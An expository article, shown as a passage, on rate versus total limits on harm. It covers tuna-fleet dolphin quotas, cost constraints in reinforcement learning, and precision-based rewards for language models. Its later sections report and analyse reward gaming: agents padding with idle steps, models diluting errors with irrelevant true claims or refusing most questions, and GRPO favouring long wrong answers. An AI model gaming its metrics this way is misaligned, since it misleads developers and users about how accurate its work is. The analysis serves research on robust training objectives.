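The rule still put pressure on foreign fleets, which had to improve a lot to match the Americans. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 1989 meeting whose participants agreed that some countries might need more time. Like the US target for aviation accidents, the rule could reduce total dolphin deaths but could not guarantee any particular number.

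### A fixed number of deaths for each vessel

In 1992, the countries fishing for tuna in the region signed the La Jolla Agreement. The US fisheries service's *Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP)* describes it as setting voluntary limits on dolphin deaths. The fleet's limit was 19,500 in 1993 and was to fall below 5,000 by 1999. Each vessel received a share. Once its crew had killed that many dolphins, the vessel had to stop setting its net around dolphins for the rest of the year, although it could still catch tuna in other ways.

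If 100 vessels share a limit of 19,500 dolphin deaths equally, each is allowed 195. A crew that kills four dolphins per set reaches its limit during its 49th set, while a crew that kills one dolphin in every two sets can make 390 sets. Making more sets no longer raises a vessel's limit, so a skipper who wants to keep fishing around dolphins has to kill fewer per set.

Each vessel's share was a running budget of dolphin deaths, like the budgets some developers may want to keep for harm by AI agents. It could work only if someone counted the deaths on every trip. James Joseph, the director of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), told the 1989 meeting that observers on a third of trips were enough to estimate the total for the international fleet. But a sample of trips cannot show whether a particular vessel has used up its share, so the 1992 agreement required an observer on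 every large vessel.

Observers also had to be able to report honestly. At the 1989 meeting, a representative of Friends of Animals asked about reports that crews had intimidated observers, and NMFS replied that it investigated such problems.

Dividing the total limit among vessels mattered because a single limit for the fleet would have given each skipper little reason to be careful. If one of 100 vessels avoids ten dolphin deaths under a shared limit, the other 99 get most of the allowance this frees up, whereas under individual limits the careful skipper keeps all of it.

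The shares also had to add up to the fleet's total, so each would shrink if more vessels joined. With 20 more vessels in the example, each share would fall from 195 to about 162. Basing shares on past deaths would have rewarded the worst skippers with the largest allowances.

### Why deaths fell

The table gives IATTC's estimates of yearly dolphin deaths, in round numbers.

| Year | Dolphin deaths |
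|---|---|
| 1986 | 133,000 |
| 1989 | 97,000 |
| 1990 | 53,000 |
| 1991 | 27,000 |
| 1992 | 15,500 |
| 1993 | 3,600 |
| 1998 | 2,000 |

Dolphin deaths fell by 88% between 1986 and 1992, before the vessel limits took effect, and by another 77% in 1993, when the limits began. The limits therefore can't explain most of the overall fall, but the timing suggests that they had a large effect that year.

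The fleet's total limit can't have forced the reduction in 1993, because it allowed 4,000 more deaths than had occurred the year before. The individual shares put more pressure on skippers, especially those with high death rates. One disastrous set could use up much of a vessel's share, so even a careful skipper had reason to keep plenty in reserve. This may help explain why the fleet used less than a fifth of its total.

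In April 1990, the three largest US tuna canners also announced that they would stop buying tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins. This and the import rule gave foreign fleets a strong commercial reason to change. Many US vessels had already moved to the western Pacific in the 1980s, after an El Niño and for economic reasons.

Crews also became better at releasing dolphins. They could pull the net backwards so that its edge sank and the dolphins escaped, and a panel of fine mesh helped keep them from getting tangled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that between 1985 and 1989, the IATTC gave foreign vessels 56 floodlights for rescues in the dark and carried out 75 gear inspections or net alignments. It also ran workshops for skippers.

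These changes probably account for much of the fall before 1993, and better equipment made the vessel limits easier to meet. But Martin Hall, chief scientist of IATTC's dolphin programme, had said at the 1989 meeting that managing skippers' performance would be the quickest way to reduce deaths. The vessel limits did this directly, which makes it more plausible that they caused much of the sudden drop in 1993.

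### Deaths outside the count

A limit on observed dolphin deaths does not cover dolphins that die later from injury or stress. In 1989, US vessels captured an average of 667 dolphins per set and killed four. If 1% of the 663 released dolphins later died, the true number of deaths would be more than twice the official count.

A single limit for all dolphins has the same weakness as a single percentage for all skates. Most of the deaths could occur in one vulnerable population while the total stayed low. Each population needs its own limit to be protected, and this requires observers to identify the dolphins correctly.

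The most serious objection is that vessels can stay within their dolphin limits by harming other animals instead. Tuna also gather around floating logs, where crews can catch them without surrounding dolphins. But Rodriguez and colleagues note that these tuna are smaller than those found with dolphins, and that sharks, sea turtles and billfish gather around the same logs. A vessel that has used up its dolphin limit, or wants to save it, may therefore catch more of these animals and more young tuna.

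How much this matters depends on how many vessels switch and how many other animals each set kills. A low number of dolphin deaths doesn't show whether the fishery as a whole is doing less damage. A regulator would also have to count the other species caught and limit the catch of any that could not withstand more fishing. Harm to other species would not justify returning to a limit on dolphin deaths per set, which would leave those species just as unprotected and remove the cap on total dolphin deaths.

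## Average, discounted and total cost limits in reinforcement learning

Like the regulators of the tuna fleets, people who train AI agents can limit either the rate of harm or the total. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn more of a numerical reward. Researchers who also want to limit harm usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this model the de facto standard.

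The limit in such a model can apply to the average harm per step, a discounted sum of harm, or the total harm in an episode. For the simple agent described below, this choice can change the amount of harm allowed by a factor of a thousand.

### A separate measure of harm

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost, which measures the harm at each step, and a limit, d. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most d.

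A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable level of harm directly.

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. The risky action earns a reward of 1 and has a 5% chance of causing one harm. The idle action earns nothing and causes no harm. Without a limit, the agent takes the risky action every time, so it should cause about 5,000 harms in 100,000 steps.

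### An average per step

An average limit requires

(1/n) × E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d, as n grows without end

where c₁ is the cost at the first step, n is the number of steps and E is the expected value. Suppose d is 0.01 harms per step. If the agent takes the risky action on a share p of its steps, its average cost is 0.05p, so p can be at most 20%. The agent can comply by choosing at random at each step. As Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, point out, the best policy under a constraint may have to be random.

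The agent can continue like this for ever. Its expected harm is 10 after 1,000 steps and 1,000 after 100,000 steps. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) defines an agent's excess cost as its total cost minus the limit multiplied by the number of steps, so the total cost allowed grows the longer the agent runs.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) uses the same measure, the sum of cost minus limit over all steps. For the toy agent, an idle step adds −0.01 and a risky step adds 0.04 on average, so four idle steps offset one risky step, much as van deliveries offset motorcycle deliveries for the courier firm.

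A long-run average is also unaffected by any burst of harm that eventually ends. The agent could take the risky action at each of its first million steps, causing 50,000 expected harms instead of 10,000, and then take it at only 20% of steps. It would still comply, because the 40,000 extra harms add almost nothing to the average once the number of steps is large enough.

To address this, researchers also bound how far an agent can exceed its total cost allowance in a finite run. In Singh and colleagues' method, the expected excess grows roughly with the two-thirds power of running time, so an agent that runs eight times as long could exceed its allowance by about four times as much. Chen and colleagues reduced this bound to a constant for problems in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy. Both results limit only the excess, while the allowance itself keeps growing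 as the agent runs.

### A discounted sum

A discounted limit gives less weight to later costs. It requires

E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a harm 100 steps later counts about 37% as much as one now, and a harm 500 steps later counts less than 1%.

For an agent with a steady cost, this kind of limit works like an average limit, even though it applies to a sum. If the cost is 0.01 at every step, the discounted sum is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. With a limit of 1, the toy agent can therefore take the risky action on 20% of its steps forever, just as it could under the average limit. After 100,000 steps, the expected number of harms is 1,000, but the discounted sum never exceeds 1.

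A limit of d on the discounted sum of costs allows a steady cost of (1 − γ)d per step. Even when a policy's cost or reward varies over time, the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the long-run average as γ approaches 1 (Zhang and Ross, 2021, *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*).

At lower values of γ, delaying harm can make the discounted limit much looser. Suppose the toy agent idles for 161 steps and then takes the risky action every time. The agent complies with the limit because the later harms are discounted so heavily that their sum, measured from the start, is only 0.99. In 100,000 steps it would cause almost 5,000 expected harms, nearly as many as with no limit. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, argue more generally that discounted costs encourage policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

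A designer could rule out this delayed policy by requiring the discounted sum of future costs to stay below 1 at every step, not just the first. But the agent could still take the risky action 20% of the time forever.

A discounted limit does bound expected total harm if the run has a fixed chance of ending at each step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the fact that a discounted sum is equivalent to the expected total over a run of random length. With a γ of 0.99, each step has a 1% chance of being the last, and the average run has 100 steps. If an agent's runs end this way, a discounted limit of 1 caps the expected harm in each run at 1.

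A discounted limit also gives some protection over short fixed periods. Every cost in the first 100 steps has a weight of at least 0.37, so a limit of 1 keeps expected harm over those steps below about 2.7. Over the first 500 steps, the cap is about 150, which does not constrain an agent that could cause only 25 expected harms in that time.

The designer can make the limit stricter by raising γ and leaving d at 1. With a γ of 0.9999, the allowed steady cost falls to 0.0001 per step, or 10 expected harms in 100,000 steps. But Zhang and Ross report that leading algorithms typically break down when γ is too close to 1.

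### A total per episode

Many training tasks consist of episodes, such as games or deliveries, after which the agent starts again. A total limit on an episode of n steps requires

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

A total cost limit caps the same sum as the average limit, without dividing it by n. With a limit of 1, the toy agent can take 20 risky actions, since 20 × 0.05 = 1, and must then idle until the episode ends. A longer episode doesn't let it take more risky actions.

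The allowance, however, resets with each episode. In 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent can cause 100 expected harms. If the designer divides the same 100,000 steps into 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, the agent can cause 1,000 expected harms, as many as under the average limit. An agent that could end episodes at will would take 20 risky actions, end the episode and start again, so it would never need to idle and the limit would not reduce its harm.

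The table compares the limits over 100,000 steps.

| Limit | Risky actions | Reward | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Average of 0.01 per step | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Discounted sum of 1, with steady behaviour | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Total of 1 per episode of 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Total of 1 for the whole run | 20 | 20 | 1 |

A per-episode limit is therefore a ratio limit across a series of episodes. Applying the limit to the running total doesn't necessarily change this. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares a minimum reward for every episode with a minimum for all episodes so far combined. The accounting is similar for a maximum harm. Under the combined requirement, an agent can use surplus reward from early episodes to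 make up for a worse episode later. Neither requirement fixes the number of episodes.

### Expected harm and actual harm

All three formulas limit expected harm, so even the strictest one doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. If the toy agent takes 20 risky actions, it has a 36% chance of causing no harm and a 26% chance of causing at least two harms.

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stop. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to take the action five times and then stop. If only expected damage must stay within 5, an optimal policy is to take the action with probability 5/6 each time and otherwise stop. A third of episodes would then exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 40 would reach 20.

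If the budget counted actual harm, the toy agent could take the risky action until it caused its first harm and then idle for ever. It would still take 20 risky actions on average, so it would earn as much as before, but it would never cause a second harm. This works only if the agent finds out about each harm before it acts again.

Such budgets can be hard to use in more realistic tasks. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) gave simulated robots a running record of their remaining cost budget and penalized them for exceeding it. They also tried three other kinds of constraint. In a navigation task with many hazards, stricter settings pushed the robots' reward towards zero, but the average cost of their worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130, compared with a budget of 25. On two simulated running tasks, several other methods kept the worst episodes within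 the budget without losing most of the reward.

Another option is to limit the chance of any harm. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a constraint that requires an agent, with a given probability, to stay within a safe set of states for the whole run. If the toy agent had to avoid all harm with 95% probability, it could take exactly one risky action, however long it ran. This constraint limits the chance of a first harm but not the number of harms that might follow, so it is best for harms so serious that even one is unacceptable.

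### What the multiplier prices

Many of these agents learn through the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into an adjustable fine. It works with the expression

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the fine for one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward after fines. Then it compares the agent's cost with the limit and raises λ if the cost is too high or lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost is too low.

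Suppose the toy agent is under the average limit and the fine starts at 10. The risky action is then worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent takes it at every step and causes five times the harm allowed, so the algorithm raises the fine. At 30, the risky action is worth −0.5, so the agent always idles and the algorithm lowers the fine. The fine balances at 20, where the two actions are worth the same.

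A fine of 20 gives the agent no reason to prefer either action, so the fine alone doesn't hold the agent to 20% risky actions. The fine may swing above and below 20 while the agent alternates between always taking the risky action and always idling. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) describes this kind of oscillation and reduces it by adding a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost.

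The multiplier also measures how much more reward the agent could earn under a looser limit, a role similar to that of the credit price under California's fuel standard. If the designer raises a total limit from 1 expected harm to 2, the toy agent can take 20 more risky actions and earn 20 more reward. Under the average limit, each additional expected harm also brings 20 more reward. The multiplier is therefore 20 in both cases and doesn't measure total harm, which is 1 expected harm under the original total limit and 1,000 in 100,000 steps under the average limit.

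OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated safety tasks, explains the method with a self-driving car. The trainer chooses an "acceptable collision rate", which taken literally is a ratio limit, and adjusts the penalty for collisions until the car meets it.

The method doesn't guarantee that an agent will meet its limit. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, Tetteh and Fleming found that agents trained with three common algorithms, two of them Lagrangian, had average costs of 47 to 52.

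### Adding idle steps

An agent could exploit an average limit most easily if it decided when to finish. Suppose a job requires 50 risky actions, each with an expected cost of 0.05, and the designer limits the average cost over each job to 0.01 per step. The agent could meet this limit by adding 200 idle steps, but the total expected cost would still be 2.5. A total limit of 1 would stop the agent after 20 risky actions, however many idle steps it added.

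This effect follows from the formulas and is not an experimental finding. Whether an agent would learn to add idle steps depends on how the designer applies the limit during training. Suppose the agent receives its reward minus λ × (cost − d) at every step, where λ is the fine and d is the limit. With a fine of 20 and a limit of 0.01, an idle step earns 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Ethanol producers receive the same kind of payment under California's fuel standard. The payment gives the agent a direct incentive to keep going if it chooses the episode's length, but doesn't affect its choices if the length is fixed, because all policies then receive the same total payment.

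Chen and colleagues' algorithm does not reward idle steps in this way, because it subtracts only the penalty for actual cost from the reward and uses the limit separately to update the multiplier. Extra idle steps would still lower the measured average cost and so reduce the penalty later, but each policy update treats the current penalty as fixed. The agent therefore has much less incentive to waste time, although a developer who selected agents by their average cost could still choose one that wastes time.

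Common benchmark tasks can't show much about padding, because agents can't prolong an episode beyond its maximum length. In an episode that lasts the full 1,000 steps, an agent can only idle by doing less of something else. Tetteh and Fleming warn that an agent can reduce its cost by ceasing to do its task. In their tests, agents trained with the CPO algorithm kept their average cost to 19, within the limit of 25, but earned a reward of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best agents. That may be a poor way to do the job, but it reduces total harm, which padding does not. A test for padding would have to let agents choose when to finish and then compare their total harm as well as their average. Similar tests would be useful for language models whose rewards depend on errors per claim.

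### What papers and benchmarks limit

Most research uses discounted or per-episode limits. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that almost all recent work on learning under constraints used these, because average limits are harder to handle mathematically. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes limits on expected cumulative cost as among the most popular. They are popular partly because they give cost the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can easily combine the two with a multiplier.

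In their survey, Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint. Some cap the cost over an episode, some cap the cost of each step, and one caps the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. All seven apply within an episode of fixed length, although they note that the main ideas extend to endless tasks. None of the seven limits the total harm an agent causes across all its episodes.

Papers from 2026 still use both common forms, discounted and total cost limits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a discounted budget, while *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits expected cost over a finite episode. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an undiscounted budget for an episode and uses what remains to set a maximum cost for the next action.

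Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks for testing such agents, limits the total cost of each episode. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming studied, the limit was 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. In the running tasks, a robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step that it exceeds a speed limit, so it may speed on 25 steps, or 2.5%, of a full episode. Over 1,000 full episodes, that allows 25,000 steps of speeding.

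Algorithms often use discounted sums to learn these tasks, even though the benchmark measures undiscounted totals. Li, Kim and Herbert convert one into the other by multiplying the episode limit by

(1 − γⁿ) / ((1 − γ) × n)

where n is the length of the episode. With a γ of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a limit of 10 per episode becomes a discounted limit of about 1. This is the toy agent's discounted limit, and it allows the same steady cost of 0.01 per step. The conversion is only approximate, but their algorithm adjusts the multiplier using the actual cost of completed episodes, so the undiscounted total still determines the fine.

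*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) stresses that the limit and the cost must be on the same scale. If a developer entered the episode limit of 10 as a discounted limit without converting it, the agent could incur a steady cost of 0.1 per step, or 100 in an episode.

Benchmarks can also miss harm that occurs during training. Li, Kim and Herbert's method met the limit on all seven of their tasks by the end of training, but its average cost on one running task had earlier peaked at 126, against a limit of 10. Such a peak is harmless in a simulator but would matter for a robot learning in a real factory.

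Ray and colleagues proposed measuring harm throughout training with a "cost rate", the average cost over all training steps. This is a clear improvement on testing only the finished agent. But because the cost rate is a ratio, it doesn't show which of two agents caused more harm if one trained for longer. If all the agents train for the same number of steps, the cost rate and the total cost rank them identically.

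### Tasks with no natural end

Average limits are easiest to justify for agents that run continuously. Zhang and Ross give robot locomotion and queue management as examples of tasks with no natural episodes. The total reward or cost of such a task is typically infinite, so a designer needs another way to compare policies. A discounted sum is finite, but it gives more weight to near-term performance. Aggarwal and colleagues prefer averages because an average gives the present and the future equal weight.

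Singh and colleagues give the example of a wireless device that sends packets over an unreliable connection. The device should use as little power as possible while keeping its average queue of waiting packets below a limit. Limiting the sum of queue lengths over the device's lifetime would make little sense, because even an excellent device would eventually exceed any fixed total. Users care about how long their packets wait, and a long queue last year doesn't lengthen today's wait.

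Training directly on averages may also work better in practice. Agnihotri and colleagues trained simulated robots this way, and their algorithm outperformed adapted versions of discounted algorithms. They found that raising an existing algorithm's discount factor was not an adequate substitute.

But an average suits some costs better than others, even within the same task. The wireless device in Singh and colleagues' example runs on a battery. If a solar panel recharges the battery at a steady rate, a limit on average power use makes sense. If nothing recharges it, the battery limits total energy, and lowering average power use only makes the device last longer. Collisions and leaked medical records are more like the battery that isn't recharged, since an hour of safe operation does not undo them.

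A limit on total harm over an agent's whole life can be too strict for continuous work. The toy agent would earn 20 and then be useless. The designer could instead renew the allowance, for example by permitting 10 expected harms in every 1,000 steps. This allows the same long-run rate as an average limit of 0.01 but prevents the million-step burst described earlier. Total harm would still grow for as long as the agent ran, so the designer would also have to decide how many times to renew the allowance.

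## Rewards per claim and penalties per token in language-model training

An agent under an average cost limit can comply by adding idle steps. Similarly, a language model can raise its factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, by adding true statements to an answer that contains false ones. Developers who want fewer factual errors often measure precision, and researchers have seen models raise it with facts that nobody asked for.

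GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for language models, also uses a ratio, dividing the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. This weakens the training signal against long wrong answers without changing their score.

### Diluting errors with true claims

Suppose a developer allows at most 20% of the claims in an answer to be false. A model writes a biography with seven true claims and three false ones.

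| What the model does | True claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| Corrects one false claim | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Adds five true but irrelevant claims | 12 | 3 | 20% |
| Keeps only its most reliable claim | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The developer wanted the errors corrected. Like the courier firm's counter parcels, the irrelevant claims bring the answer within the limit, but all three errors remain.

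Once the answer meets the limit, more filler brings no further benefit. But if the developer rewards precision instead of setting a limit, every further true claim raises the score. With 50 irrelevant claims, precision would reach 95%, but the three errors would remain.

### What happened when Meta rewarded precision

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write long factual answers. They used software called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports each claim. Their reward for a properly formatted answer was

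S/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a language model acting as judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

An early experiment showed why relevance needed its own term. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model said he was an immigration attorney, gave no further details about him, and then listed a long series of correct facts about immigration law. A model could go further and recite the same Wikipedia article in response to every question.

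The table shows Chen and colleagues' results from training the model with different combinations of the terms. The figures are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
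| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, precision rose by 24.7 percentage points but the win rate fell to 43.5%, a drop Chen and colleagues attribute to less relevant facts. The number of unsupported claims fell by more than half. Judging by the average counts, that fall accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gain in precision, and dilution by additional supported claims accounts for the rest.

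Dilution is much clearer when the reward also includes detail. The model trained this way made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than the model trained on precision alone, and 0.4 more unsupported ones. Precision rose by almost five points without any reduction in errors, and the win rate fell further. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

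The last two rows have practically the same precision, but answers in the last row contain a third more unsupported claims. Someone who compared the two models by precision alone would miss this.

### Answers with almost no claims

A model can also raise precision by making fewer claims. Chen and colleagues report that optimizing only for factuality can produce much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to write than 50 facts without an error. Shortening an answer raises its expected precision only if some claims are more likely to be true than others and the model keeps the likelier ones.

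At an earlier stage, Chen and colleagues trained the model on the most precise of ten sample answers to each question, which raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. For another method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they used only pairs of similar length so that the model would not simply learn to be brief.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for making models more accurate. One of them, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, although its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. FAITH trains on questions with very short answers, and the model kept answering that way when asked to write a biography, so the brevity did not come from a precision reward. But the result shows that an almost empty answer can rank first on precision.

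Measured precision also depends heavily on how answers without any claims are scored. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual questions, FAITH's precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues counted these answers as zero and 78% when they excluded them.

Refusals cause a similar problem. After training with another method, KnowRL, a model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the number of correct answers out of 500 fell from nine to two, because the model refused 93% of the questions instead of 10%. Wrong answers also fell, from about 440 to 33. That could be worthwhile where wrong answers are dangerous, but the rise in accuracy doesn't mean the model learned more facts.

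### Why more claims earn more

Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of their precision term to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that this also favours longer answers. If P is precision, then S = P × T, so

S/(T + 1) = P × T/(T + 1)

The fraction T/(T + 1) grows with T, so at 80% precision an answer with 100 claims scores higher (0.79) than an answer with 10 claims (0.73), even though it contains 20 unsupported claims rather than two.

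This bonus is tiny for long answers. Going from 50 to 100 claims at 80% precision adds less than 0.01 to the score. The bonus matters more for very short answers. A single true claim scores only 0.5, less than the biography with three errors, which scores 7/11, or 0.64. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues' model still made about 40 claims per answer after training on precision alone.

Easy true claims bring a larger gain because they also raise precision. Correcting one false claim in the biography would increase its score from 0.64 to 8/11, or 0.73. Adding five true but irrelevant claims would increase it more, to 12/16, or 0.75. Deleting all three false claims would increase it to 0.88, but the model would have to identify them first.

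The added claims don't have to be certain, either. If a new claim has probability p of being supported, adding it raises the expected score when

(S + p)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1)

which simplifies to p > S/(T + 1). For the biography, p only has to exceed 64%. A claim with a 70% chance of being true therefore raises the expected score while adding 0.3 expected errors. California's fuel standard similarly rewards any fuel whose carbon intensity is below the limit, even though the fuel emits some carbon. In the precision reward, each answer's own score sets the threshold, so a model gains from less reliable claims when the rest of its answer is poor.

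### Filler in an independent test

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of Meta's method, which they call FactGRPO. They trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on Alpaca-Fact. In the original training, Chen and colleagues had reported increases from 25.9% to 47.1% and from 60.2% to 79.7%. The number of supported claims fell in the shorter run but had risen in the original. These results are weak evidence of what the full training would have achieved.

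The first run accidentally left out the relevance term, and some of its answers were filler. An answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones, but contained no facts about Suarez. It scored 0.93 for precision. An answer about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

Amatya and colleagues then repeated the training with the full reward and used that version in their main comparison. They found filler (claims that evidence supports but that don't address the request) in 36% of its biographies. Answers with more filler earned higher rewards on average.

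But the reward probably didn't cause most of this filler. For every method that wrote long answers, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained it, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims and recalculated precision, it fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The untrained model's precision fell by about 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca-Fact. Of the models that wrote long answers, FactGRPO lost the least on biographies and the most on Alpaca-Fact. The short run therefore provides no clear evidence that the reward increased filler overall, even though the formula rewards it.

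The losses may also be too high, because the automatic filter removed some relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. They also confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore labelled supported but only 65% of those it labelled unsupported, so counts of unsupported claims probably overstate the number of errors.

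### Relevance terms and necessity checks

In Chen and colleagues' full training, adding a relevance term to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the term in their much shorter run.

The term does not fully prevent filler. It adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so an irrelevant answer can still outscore a relevant one if its precision term is more than 0.1 higher. The Suarez answer would earn 0.93 without the bonus, while a relevant answer with a precision term of 0.34 would earn 0.44 with it. The judge also compares whole answers, so a few irrelevant sentences don't reduce the bonus if the judge still prefers the answer. A larger weight would discourage answers like the one about Suarez, but it would also make training depend more on the judge's preferences, which may not match factual accuracy.

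Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, checked every sentence instead. They first rewarded a model for covering items on a checklist, such as the points a good medical answer should include. The model's coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but its answers became almost four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time.

Ryu and colleagues therefore combined coverage with a stricter form of precision in a reward called FORK. A grading model matches each sentence to the checklist items it helps to cover. Each item has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. A sentence counts towards precision only if it has enough credit and its facts are correct.

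With this kind of check, irrelevant true claims lower the score. Suppose each claim in the biography is a separate sentence and all seven true ones are necessary. If the model adds five irrelevant true claims, precision falls from 7/10 (70%) to 7/15 (47%).

The model trained with FORK covered 32.5% of the checklist in answers less than half as long as those from the coverage reward. The judge preferred its answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the best coverage reward Ryu and colleagues tested.

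The necessity check depends on the quality of the grader and the checklist. The grader's judgments of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. If the checklist omits a useful warning, the grader could also count that warning as padding. Precision is still a ratio, so an answer with two bad sentences out of 10 has the same precision as one with 20 out of 100. Sharing the credit makes it harder to lengthen an answer in this way, but a question with a longer checklist still allows more errors at the same score.

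A trainer could avoid dilution by penalizing each error by a fixed amount, but the model may then stop answering. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model with probability p of being right averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points when it attempts a question, so refusing scores higher on average whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. In the other run, an initial stage of training on examples and a lower learning rate kept refusals near 0.2%.

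### Lighter penalties for long wrong answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, has a model write several answers to each question. In mathematics, a correct answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It does this by adjusting the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. GRPO spreads the advantage over the whole answer:

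weight per token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Suppose a model writes two correct answers, which score 1, and two wrong ones, which score 0. One answer of each kind has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong answers −1.

| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token, divided by the answer's length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
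|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 100 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length in tokens, so each token in an answer ten times as long receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more strongly, and long ones can become a larger share of the remaining errors. Among correct answers, dividing the reward by length favours short ones.

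Unlike dilution in factual precision, padding a wrong answer doesn't change its score, which is 0 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Padding only reduces the answer's weight in training. The update is the same as if the trainer had skipped the division by length and given the short wrong answer an advantage of −0.01 and the long one −0.001. Training therefore pushes a model that can't find the correct answer towards longer wrong answers.

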